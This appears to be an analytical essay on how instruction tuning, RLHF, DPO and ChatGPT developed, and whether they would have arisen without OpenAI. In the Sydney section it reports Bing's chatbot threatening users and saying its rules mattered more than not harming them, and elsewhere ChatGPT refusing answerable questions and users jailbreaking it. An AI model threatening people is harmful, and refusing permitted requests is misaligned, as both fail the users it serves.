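| GPT-3 | OpenAI | InstructGPT as a base model, the others as an example | Dependence for InstructGPT, contact for the others |
| LaMDA's base model | Google | FLAN and LaMDA | Dependence |
| T5 | Google | T0 | Dependence |
| Instruction tuning | Google's FLAN | Sparrow's rule model | Citation |

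The labels in the last column are judgements. For example, OpenAI used Anthropic's three criteria, "helpful, honest, and harmless", to describe its goals in the InstructGPT paper. But OpenAI had released an instruction-following model eleven months before Anthropic published the criteria, so it didn't need them to build one. Sparrow's developers aimed for a "helpful, correct, and harmless" assistant, replacing "honest" with "correct".

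T0 depended much more on T5. Colin Raffel, the first author of the T5 paper, also helped lead the work on T0. The version of T5 that BigScience used came from a Google project led by Brian Lester, who was also an author of the FLAN paper. Without T5, BigScience would have needed another public model, and the versions of BART and GPT-2 that other groups tuned in 2021 had less than a tenth as many parameters. BigScience could therefore have done similar work without the FLAN team, but it would have struggled to do so without Google.

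Natural Instructions was more separate from the Google and BigScience projects than those two were from each other. It tuned Facebook's BART and was published before Google's FLAN. OpenAI had started even earlier. Instruction tuning therefore started separately at least three times within nine months, at OpenAI, in the Natural Instructions group, and at Google and BigScience. All of them had GPT-3 as an example and relied on earlier pretrained models, but none of the three efforts depended on the others.

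### One group of people, three laboratories

Preference training had fewer independent origins. Christiano recounts its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and led the team that first applied the method to language models, then later left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team and produced the 2020 work on summaries, which he thought made the method nearly ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to use it in OpenAI's products, which became a separate team. When Christiano left at the start of 2021, Leike took over his team.

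Leike had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, so he and Irving in effect exchanged laboratories. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote it, left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the first two authors on the GPT-3 paper. Askell also moved to Anthropic, but she is an author on the InstructGPT paper because of work she had done at OpenAI.

By 2022, all three laboratories that trained assistants with RLHF had a senior staff member who had helped develop the method in 2017–2019.

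### Does Anthropic count as separate evidence?

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong, raised this problem in a debate with Christiano under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had written that it was increasingly overdetermined that someone would use RLHF. Habryka replied that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up the method by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic. He thought Anthropic shouldn't count because it had to a large extent the same employees. He also argued that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, plenty of time for others to try. (The actual interval was two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.)

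He is right about Anthropic's leaders but less so about the team that had developed RLHF for language models. The 2020 paper on summaries has nine authors. Four of them (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano) also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, while only Amodei co-wrote Anthropic's. Anthropic had to rebuild OpenAI's method with mostly different people, new software, its own base model and no customers. It also changed the method in several ways.

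How strongly Anthropic's work suggests that the method would have developed without OpenAI depends on how much of OpenAI's work we imagine removing. If OpenAI had cancelled InstructGPT in the middle of 2021, Anthropic's founders would already have left and would probably have published much the same paper in April 2022, so Anthropic is good evidence that the method would have survived the cancellation. If OpenAI had never worked on learning from preferences at all, Anthropic's founders would not have gained experience with it there, so Habryka is right to leave Anthropic out when considering that case.

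Habryka said he would be more convinced by RLHF teams at organisations that had not been influenced by Christiano's involvement and were not closely tied to his opinions. Shared opinions may lead people to make the same choice. Many of those who developed RLHF wanted to make AI safer. If they had become convinced that it mainly made AI more profitable, they might have dropped it at all three laboratories at once, no matter how separate their software and data were.

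Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected he would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument against the work. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Neither could show what Schulman would have done. But GPT-3 was hard to use in products, which gave OpenAI a commercial motive to build InstructGPT regardless of what safety researchers thought.

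### Does Sparrow pass the test?

Habryka's list left out DeepMind, which had published two systems trained with RLHF, GopherCite and Sparrow, before ChatGPT was released. DeepMind also contributed to the 2017 paper, which gives it a better claim than Anthropic to have been involved from the start.

Sparrow still fails Habryka's test. Irving, who helped supervise it, had led OpenAI's first preference work on language models. Like Christiano, he saw RLHF as a step towards harder safety problems, and his interest in debate between AI systems resembles the Sparrow team's hope that dialogue would help people judge AI outputs.

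It's hard to tell how much DeepMind needed Irving. The laboratory knew the method in 2017 but published no language model trained with it until 2022. Irving's arrival may have made the difference, or DeepMind may have lacked a good enough language model until it built Gopher, which it announced in December 2021. Both changes came between DeepMind's 2018 plan for reward modeling and GopherCite, so the dates alone don't show which one made the difference.

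DeepMind depended much less on InstructGPT. GopherCite appeared less than two months after OpenAI's announcement, and DeepMind's contractors had by then rated more than 33,000 pairs of answers, so they must have started before the announcement. DeepMind would probably have published GopherCite and then Sparrow even if OpenAI had never built InstructGPT.

The table gives the gaps for several different absences, with the main reason to doubt each one.

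| What is missing | Next comparable project | Gap | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | T0, October 2021 | 1 month | T0 also depended on Google, through T5 |
| FLAN and T0 | Super-Natural Instructions, April 2022 | 7 months | Its makers could have read both papers |
| InstructGPT | GopherCite, March 2022 | 2 months | GopherCite only answered questions |
| InstructGPT, for general requests | Anthropic's RLHF assistant, April 2022 | 3 months | Former OpenAI staff led the company |
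| All RLHF projects led by current or former OpenAI staff | None from the five organisations before ChatGPT | More than 10 months | Others might have started if the field had been empty |

The first four gaps are short and together involve several organisations, so losing any one project of 2021 or 2022 would probably have delayed its method by months rather than years. The last row concerns the loss of a whole group of people, and its gap has no clear end.

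### Possible starts outside the group

Without OpenAI, academic researchers might have introduced the idea of training a language system on a learned model of human judgement at almost the same time. Böhm and colleagues published their learned reward for summaries in the same month as OpenAI's GPT-2 work, so neither group can have waited for the other's paper. Böhm and colleagues could have read the 2017 paper, but the formula the two papers share was decades old, so using it doesn't show that they depended on OpenAI.

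Jaques and colleagues' work is even harder to describe as derived from OpenAI's language work, because they published first and OpenAI took the KL penalty from them. But they preferred to learn from users' reactions instead of asking for judgements, so without OpenAI's influence their work might have led to assistants that learn from how users behave rather than from comparisons made by paid raters.

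The idea would probably have survived through these academic groups. It is much less certain that one of them would have built an assistant, since they lacked the models and the money. The important question is how long it would have taken someone with both to take up the academic work.

Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 show that large companies were already starting to train chatbots on human judgements by other methods. Romal Thoppilan and Daniel De Freitas, listed first on the LaMDA paper, had both worked on Google's earlier chatbot Meena and had no part in OpenAI's preference papers. Neither system used reinforcement learning, so they are not independent discoveries of RLHF, but they are better evidence than Sparrow for the broader claim that someone outside Christiano's circle would have trained chatbots on human judgements.

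Clancy distinguishes ideas that look important in advance from those that don't. His distinction suggests that missing the early work would have mattered more than missing InstructGPT. Most researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 dismissed training on human feedback as impractical, so few people would likely have done his project soon if he hadn't. By 2021, anyone selling a model like GPT-3 would have had customers who wanted it to follow instructions. Christiano argued similarly in his reply to Habryka that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it later, when it did.

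## Could chat assistants have been built without reinforcement learning from human feedback?

If nobody had developed RLHF, companies could still have trained assistants to imitate good replies. In an early 2023 debate under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how well that would have worked. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good written dialogues. Habryka thought imitation would have produced a chatbot that was harder to control and perhaps not worth selling.

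Christiano gave three reasons for ChatGPT's success, none of which depends on reinforcement learning: OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users, anyone could easily try it, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

Habryka replied that good example dialogues are much harder to produce than judgements of a model's own replies. He also thought examples give developers less control over details, such as whether a chatbot says controversial things, and he considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought examples gave finer control, if anything, but that imitating them worked somewhat worse. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the series behind ChatGPT.

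Another participant guessed that the two methods' good replies are about equally good, but that the methods differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. If so, both men could be partly right, since Christiano was mostly describing typical replies and Habryka was worried about the worst ones.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Christiano's main evidence was a pair of OpenAI models built from the same base model. OpenAI finished training text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two and called the difference real but modest.

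Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* (2022) compares that model with an older one. Scale had supplied human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a good result. Both models classified 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model classified 91.6 per cent correctly and the newer one 87.2 per cent. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30 per cent higher than the older one's, and about equal to the older one's with examples.

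For a chat assistant, this gain is larger than "modest" suggests, because people seldom give a chatbot worked examples. The newer model was also much better at writing rhyming verse, and raters preferred its explanations of its classifications about 75 per cent of the time, even though the older model had an example to follow. But it was wordy, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for the older model.

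The comparison doesn't show what imitation alone can do, however, because OpenAI had used human judgement to train both models. It trained the older one with a method it called FeedME. Contractors scored outputs from various models for overall quality, and OpenAI fine-tuned the older model on those that got 7 out of 7, along with answers written by people. A discussion under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) quotes Jan Leike as saying that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 had learned from RLHF indirectly.

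The pair does show that a developer can leave out reinforcement learning as the last step and still get a useful model. OpenAI sold text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as InstructGPT models, but trained both with FeedME rather than PPO, the reinforcement learning method in the InstructGPT paper.

### A fault wrongly blamed on RLHF

For months, many outsiders believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. One of them, a researcher writing as Janus, noticed that it gave oddly uniform answers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus called this mode collapse and attributed it to RLHF, then published the *Update* after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train the model.

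Entropy is one way to measure mode collapse. It is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when the model puts most of it on a few. A model that gives each of the 101 integers the same chance has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If it gives 97 a 90 per cent chance and divides the rest equally among the other integers, the entropy falls to about 1.1 bits.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, repeated some of Janus's tests on text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. Its answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts, two of them new, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the fine-tuned models. The post suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may limit how much variety a model loses by keeping it close to its starting point.

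The writer Gwern Branwen was not convinced. In his experience, text-davinci-003 was much more repetitive than text-davinci-002, especially in poetry. Its rhyming, which Scale had counted as an improvement, continued even when he told it not to rhyme. He argued that entropy measured one token at a time can miss this repetitiveness. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn that all lead to the same result. Similarly, a model can have many ways to word each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding.

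The Conjecture researcher agreed that mode collapse is hard to measure, and had tried to compare whole outputs without success. The tests are too few to show which method reduces variety more, but they show that uniform answers are not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning. An assistant trained without it could have had the same fault.

### What happened with Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users soon learned its internal name, Sydney, and got it to argue, threaten them and declare its feelings. *AI #1* (2023) quotes the chatbot telling a user who had published its rules, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

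Habryka saw this as the test the debate had lacked. He thought Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". He relied on a comment by Gwern, who guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without access to OpenAI's feedback data or RLHF software. Willison also quoted the comment because it matched some of his own suspicions.

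He was right about the base model. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI showed Microsoft a model much more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing used an early version of GPT-4.

The evidence on RLHF is less complete. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described the safety work in detail and mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and filters for harmful content, but not reinforcement learning. A later New Yorker article, however, described hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers for Microsoft's version of GPT-4 and called the method RLHF, but did not make clear whether they did this before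 or after the February release. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing project, mentioned "RLHFed" models when he described an update at the start of March.

These accounts are easiest to reconcile if Microsoft released Sydney with little or no RLHF and added it afterwards, but this is an inference. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft may instead have tried to reuse RLHF training from an older model, and that it didn't work on the new one.

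### Why imitation can fail in long conversations

Gwern gave a technical reason to expect trouble from imitation. A model trained on good dialogues learns what to write after other good messages. If it makes a strange remark, the conversation no longer resembles its training data, so its next reply is more likely to be strange too, and the errors build up. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem because the model trains on its own replies, including bad ones, which get low scores.

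Suppose an imitation-trained chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers once it does. It will go wrong in about 5 per cent of five-turn conversations and 39 per cent of fifty-turn ones. Sydney's behaviour fitted this pattern. Parakhin said that in long conversations it mixed up who had written what and began predicting the user's next message instead of replying, as a base model might. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, at first to five turns.

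Ordinary tests can easily miss such failures. Gwern argued, about the two text-davinci models, that average accuracy on harmless tasks is a poor guide to what happens when people deliberately provoke a chatbot. Suppose a model writes a threat in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 250 conversations has about a 2.5 per cent chance of catching one, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 threats daily. The number would grow as users shared prompts that produce them. Microsoft had tested its chatbot for months in India and Indonesia and, according to Parakhin, received no complaints of this kind.

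Gwern's argument weakens Christiano's case for calling the difference modest, because the comparisons Christiano had seen were on similar tasks and did not involve abuse. But Sydney is a poor test of Christiano's claim, which was about training on good dialogues. One participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both had been trained without reinforcement learning. This suggests that Microsoft did its supervised training badly. Sydney also read live search results, which soon included articles about its own behaviour and could prompt it to repeat that behaviour.

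Habryka accepted that poor data might explain Sydney's behaviour, though he was sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT. The test never took place, because Microsoft appears to have started using RLHF within weeks. RLHF did not fully prevent failures either, since users found prompts that made ChatGPT break its rules.

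### How few examples are enough?

Later research found that a base model needs surprisingly little training to follow instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier results. In 2023, the LIMA project got strong results by fine-tuning a model on about 1,000 carefully selected instruction-response pairs. A year later, the URIAL method used no fine-tuning. It put a carefully written prompt and a few worked examples before the user's request, much as Anthropic had done with its 14 conversations in 2021. The URIAL researchers also found that an instruction-tuned model chooses the same token as its base model most of the time.

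Hewitt and colleagues asked whether a model needs to see instructions at all during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and OLMo, on only the responses from LIMA's 1,030 examples, so the models learned what good responses look like without seeing the requests they answered. A language model then compared each model's answers to new requests with those of the same base model fine-tuned on the full examples. In this length-corrected comparison, a score of 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

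| Version of Llama 2 (7B) | Wins against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses without instructions | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuned only to write poems from their titles | 23.7% |
| Base model combined with three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

OLMo gave nearly the same result, with 43.7 per cent for training on responses and 4.7 per cent for the base model. Some responses repeat the request in their opening words, which could teach a model the connection between requests and responses, but this does not seem to explain the result. Fewer than 10 per cent of responses did so, and OLMo's result barely changed when the researchers removed these openings.

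More surprisingly, a model fine-tuned only on poems still wrote recipes and biographies in ordinary prose when asked. The three rules made the model more likely to stop as its response got longer, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts.

All this suggests that the base models had already learned which responses go with which requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to a different request. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4 per cent of the time, slightly more than the instruction-tuned version (77.4 per cent). But the base model gave even higher probabilities to text that was not an answer, such as another request, so fine-tuning mainly had to make answers of any kind more likely.

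The results support Christiano's view that a little imitation can turn a base model into something like an assistant. But the comparison was between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much RLHF would have added. The test requests also didn't include attempts to make the model misbehave.

### Keeping the preferences without the reinforcement learning

Developers can train a model on human judgements without using reinforcement learning. OpenAI's FeedME did this by selecting only top-rated outputs for fine-tuning. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes rejection sampling, in which a reward model selects the outputs. The model writes several responses to each request, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best ones.

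Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others published in 2023, also removes the separate reward model. It starts from the result that ideal training with a KL penalty makes π(y|x) proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where π is the trained model, ρ its starting version, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + c(x)

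The last term is the same for every response to the request x, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If people preferred response y_w to response y_l, the loss becomes:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ) )

This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the scores are computed from the language model's own probabilities. Developers can minimise it by ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of responses, without using PPO or generating text during training.

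At the start of training, π equals ρ, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of the human's choice is 50 per cent. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance rises to only 53 per cent. A small β therefore permits large changes, as it does in RLHF.

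A drawback of basic DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of response pairs, whereas PPO keeps scoring new responses as the model changes. DPO also needs people to compare responses, so it is good evidence that assistants could do without reinforcement learning, but not that they could do without human preferences.

### What preference training still adds

Post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, now has several stages. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes supervised fine-tuning as the stage that teaches the question-and-answer format. It adds that base models are becoming more flexible because developers choose better mixtures of training data. If a base model can already answer questions fairly well, preference training is worthwhile only if it improves the answers.

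Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that people may want an assistant to be patient and thorough even though their own answers to the same questions are short, informal or incomplete. A model that perfectly imitated ordinary people's answers would therefore not be the assistant those people want.

They tested this on answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had both written the answers and voted on them. They fine-tuned two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on several answers to each question. One version gave every answer equal weight. Others gave more weight to answers with higher or lower scores, using this formula for an answer with the standardised score s:

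weight = exp(λs) / (sum of exp(λs) over all answers to the question)

If a question has two answers with scores of 1 and −1, each gets a weight of 50 per cent when λ is 0. The more popular answer gets 88 per cent when λ is 1 and 12 per cent when λ is −1.

The models that favoured popular answers got better at predicting people's preferences, and those that favoured unpopular answers got worse. Both groups got worse at predicting what people actually write. When Yuan and colleagues assigned the same weights to answers at random, the models' predictions of human writing worsened at least as much, and their predictions of preferences did not improve. DPO similarly moved models that had first learned to imitate the human answers closer to what people prefer and further from what people write.

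The equal-weight model shows the limits of imitating whatever people have written, which supports Habryka's view. But every model in the weighting experiment was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and giving better answers more weight was enough to shift the model towards people's preferences without reinforcement learning. The experiment also does not rule out Christiano's proposal, because forum posts are much less suitable examples for an assistant to imitate than dialogues that paid writers compose for the purpose.

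### Would the same methods have worked in 2021?

The newer experiments had an advantage over any run in 2021, because newer pretraining data can include many more examples of how assistants reply. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining, but there is no such assurance for Llama 2. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release can also contain conversations with chatbots. Gwern noted in 2024 that people had got replies in Sydney's style from the base version of Llama 3.1, probably because its training text included reports about Sydney. GPT-3's training data contained very little text of this kind.

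RLHF also made some of the later methods cheaper. In 2023, the Alpaca project fine-tuned a Llama model on 52,000 examples, and the model followed instructions surprisingly well. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, text-davinci-003 had written the answers, so Alpaca was imitating a model trained with RLHF. Even Hewitt and colleagues, who used LIMA's small dataset, chose their training settings by comparing outputs with those of GPT-3.5-turbo, partly on requests written by GPT-4. Without RLHF, researchers would have had weaker models to copy and would have paid people for more of the testing.

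The mathematics behind DPO, by contrast, did not depend on any newer model. Both the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL penalty were in OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2. Someone could have combined them in this way before 2021, but nobody is known to have done so, perhaps because PPO already worked.

Models of the time provide better evidence. OpenAI's first instruction-following model was trained only on written answers. Contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a similar model trained that way, so leaving out preference training would have noticeably reduced quality. But FeedME and LaMDA both used human ratings without reinforcement learning, and OpenAI sold FeedME models for most of 2022.

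Developers could therefore have built a chat assistant without reinforcement learning by 2022, probably using human ratings to choose the examples it imitated. It is less clear how such an assistant would have handled hostile members of the public, because OpenAI's customers reached text-davinci-002 mainly through its API and Google controlled LaMDA much more tightly than Microsoft controlled Sydney. Christiano expected that if companies had not adopted RLHF, it would have been because cruder methods worked just as well, not because nobody had tried it. If those methods had failed when users abused the assistant, companies would have had a strong commercial reason to look for something better.

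## Would a mass-market chatbot have come as soon without ChatGPT?

The public could already use chatbots built on large language models before ChatGPT. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022, and the start-up Character.AI opened a public test version in September. Neither found a mass audience, while ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, passed a million users within five days. How much later a mass-market chatbot would have come without ChatGPT depends mostly on two other products, a chatbot that Microsoft was already testing and OpenAI's own next model, GPT-4. Both came out within four months of ChatGPT.

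### How ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, led the work on ChatGPT. His name comes first in the release post's list of contributors, which also includes Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, and Jacob Menick, the first author of DeepMind's GopherCite paper.

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" of InstructGPT and trained it in the same three stages. The main change was in the data. Paid trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It repeated this process several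 times.

Collecting comparisons inside conversations was not a large technical step for ChatGPT, since Anthropic had already done it. ChatGPT's base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. Nothing in the published method explains why OpenAI could not have released a similar chatbot some months earlier.

Schulman had a different product in mind from Google's. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of a 2024 interview with him, he described Meena and LaMDA as more specialised chatbots that took on personas. He said people used them for fun rather than for practical jobs such as restructuring code.

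The release post lists several faults in ChatGPT, some of which came from its training. It was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. When OpenAI trained it to be more cautious, it declined questions it could have answered correctly.

### What OpenAI expected

The team was unsure whether to release a general chatbot at all. According to techyes (2024), members debated whether to offer a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman argued for keeping it broad. The team saw chatbots as a stagnant field with no successful precedents. Meta had also just withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, after it produced false research. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development.

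Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in early 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it as an "early demo" and "very much a research release". According to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

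OpenAI's board did not know the release was coming. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, and her colleague Tasha McCauley called the lack of notice "extremely concerning", according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Altman said he gave no notice because ChatGPT was a "research preview" using existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't sent an email about this release.

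This testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so some of the witnesses had reasons to make the release sound reckless or routine. Toner was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. Shivon Zilis, another former board member, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern". She is the mother of four of Musk's children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The court dismissed Musk's claims in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the evidence that expectations were low doesn't depend on this testimony, because Brockman's remark and the report of the betting pool both date from 2023, before Musk sued.

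OpenAI hurried the release even though it seemed minor. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot and told staff in November to launch one within weeks. The release date therefore depended partly on Anthropic, which had not yet released a chatbot.

### The free website and the better model

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. By late January 2023 it had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI's computers could handle, and the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to Altman's messages to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026.

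*GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* cites Altman's figure of about 24 months for GPT-3 to reach a million sign-ups. ChatGPT reached that number roughly 150 times as fast. Christiano credited the easy chat format and the public's ignorance of recent progress, but the comparison with GPT-3 can't isolate these causes, because GPT-3 was also a weaker model, cost money after a free trial and had long had a waiting list.

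Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* who had used several of the models disagreed about how much the model mattered. One thought the hype came mainly from a free, convenient chat page, and that a journalist or investor would have been about as excited by a chatbot built with imitation learning and clever prompts. Another had found dialogues with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, then noticed a clear improvement the day ChatGPT came out. A third found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying.

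These reports are easier to reconcile than they look, because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only two days before ChatGPT. Most people got the better model and the free chat page in the same week, so no one had time to see whether the model would have become popular without the page.

OpenAI had offered text-davinci-002 for months before ChatGPT, mainly to developers, without a comparable public response. BlenderBot 3 was free and easy to use, but it didn't become popular either, though it was available only in the US and its replies were often poor. A mass-market chatbot therefore seems to have needed both a strong model and an easy, free way to use it. Several companies had one of the two in November 2022.

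### Chatbots that few people could use

| Organisation | System | Who could use it before ChatGPT | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 | Adults in the United States, from August 2022 | Already public |
| Character.AI | Characters made by users | Anyone, from September 2022 | Already public |
| Google | LaMDA | Staff, and some people on a waiting list | Bard, March 2023 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Mainly staff and hired workers | March 2023 |
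| Microsoft | Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney | Test users in India and Indonesia | February 2023 |

Google had held back its chatbots the longest. It published its work on Meena in January 2020 and announced LaMDA in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting some Americans try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in narrow demonstrations, including one limited to conversation about dogs. Google said that the model could still produce inaccurate or offensive replies and that the company wanted to learn from a small number of users first.

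Google had also recently received bad publicity. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* recounts how, months before ChatGPT's release, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press that LaMDA was sentient, and the company soon fired him. After ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. This reason is believable because hundreds of millions of people relied on Google for facts, and LaMDA still got many facts wrong.

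Anthropic gave a different reason for waiting. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. If The Atlantic's report is right, waiting did not prevent a race, because a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot was enough to make OpenAI act.

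Daniel De Freitas, from the LaMDA team, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, founded Character.AI after leaving Google in 2021, frustrated that it had declined to release their chatbot. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Character.AI's site let people talk with imitations of famous or fictional characters and warned them that the replies were made up. This made errors less embarrassing, but it also made the site less useful for help with an essay or code.

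### Who would have been next?

If OpenAI had followed the advice to wait for GPT-4, it would probably have offered that model to the public as a chatbot, since the people who wanted to wait did not object to chatbots in principle and the board had been discussing a chat product. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. The release might have slipped a little without ChatGPT, because OpenAI used feedback from it to prepare for later models. Christiano expected that GPT-4 would have closed the gap between what people thought language models could do and what they could really do.

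Microsoft might have been faster. It announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It had begun the project months before ChatGPT appeared, although ChatGPT's success may have hurried the chatbot's release. But Microsoft's chatbot could have made a bad first impression. When the chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users that February, millions of people had already had a good experience with ChatGPT. Without that experience, the public and investors might have seen Sydney as another Galactica, and other companies might have become more cautious.

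Google and Anthropic are weaker candidates to have gone first. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it could act quickly once it had a competitor. It had not released a mass-market chatbot in the nearly three years between Meena and ChatGPT. In October 2022, The Decoder wrote that Google was keeping its generative models off the market mainly for ethical reasons and would release them eventually, but the release it expected was a cloud service for businesses. Anthropic's stated condition for releasing Claude was that others had already released something similar. Either company would probably have followed a successful chatbot quickly, but neither was likely to release one first.

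A delay of two to six months therefore seems most likely if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November. That estimate depends heavily on OpenAI, which built the models behind both leading alternatives. If OpenAI had not existed, the first successful chatbot might have had to come from Character.AI, or from Google if it had changed its mind, and the wait could have been much longer.

### Did ChatGPT bring in $10 billion?

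Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, a claim that depends on how well a chatbot trained by imitation would have done. Christiano thought it unreasonable to treat the $10 billion as investment that would not have happened without the release.

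Microsoft also invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, but it had planned the investment before ChatGPT's release. Nadella wrote about the coming investment in an April 2022 email, which GeekWire reported from the trial. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) covered the negotiations in October, and Fortune (2023) reported that documents for investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal.

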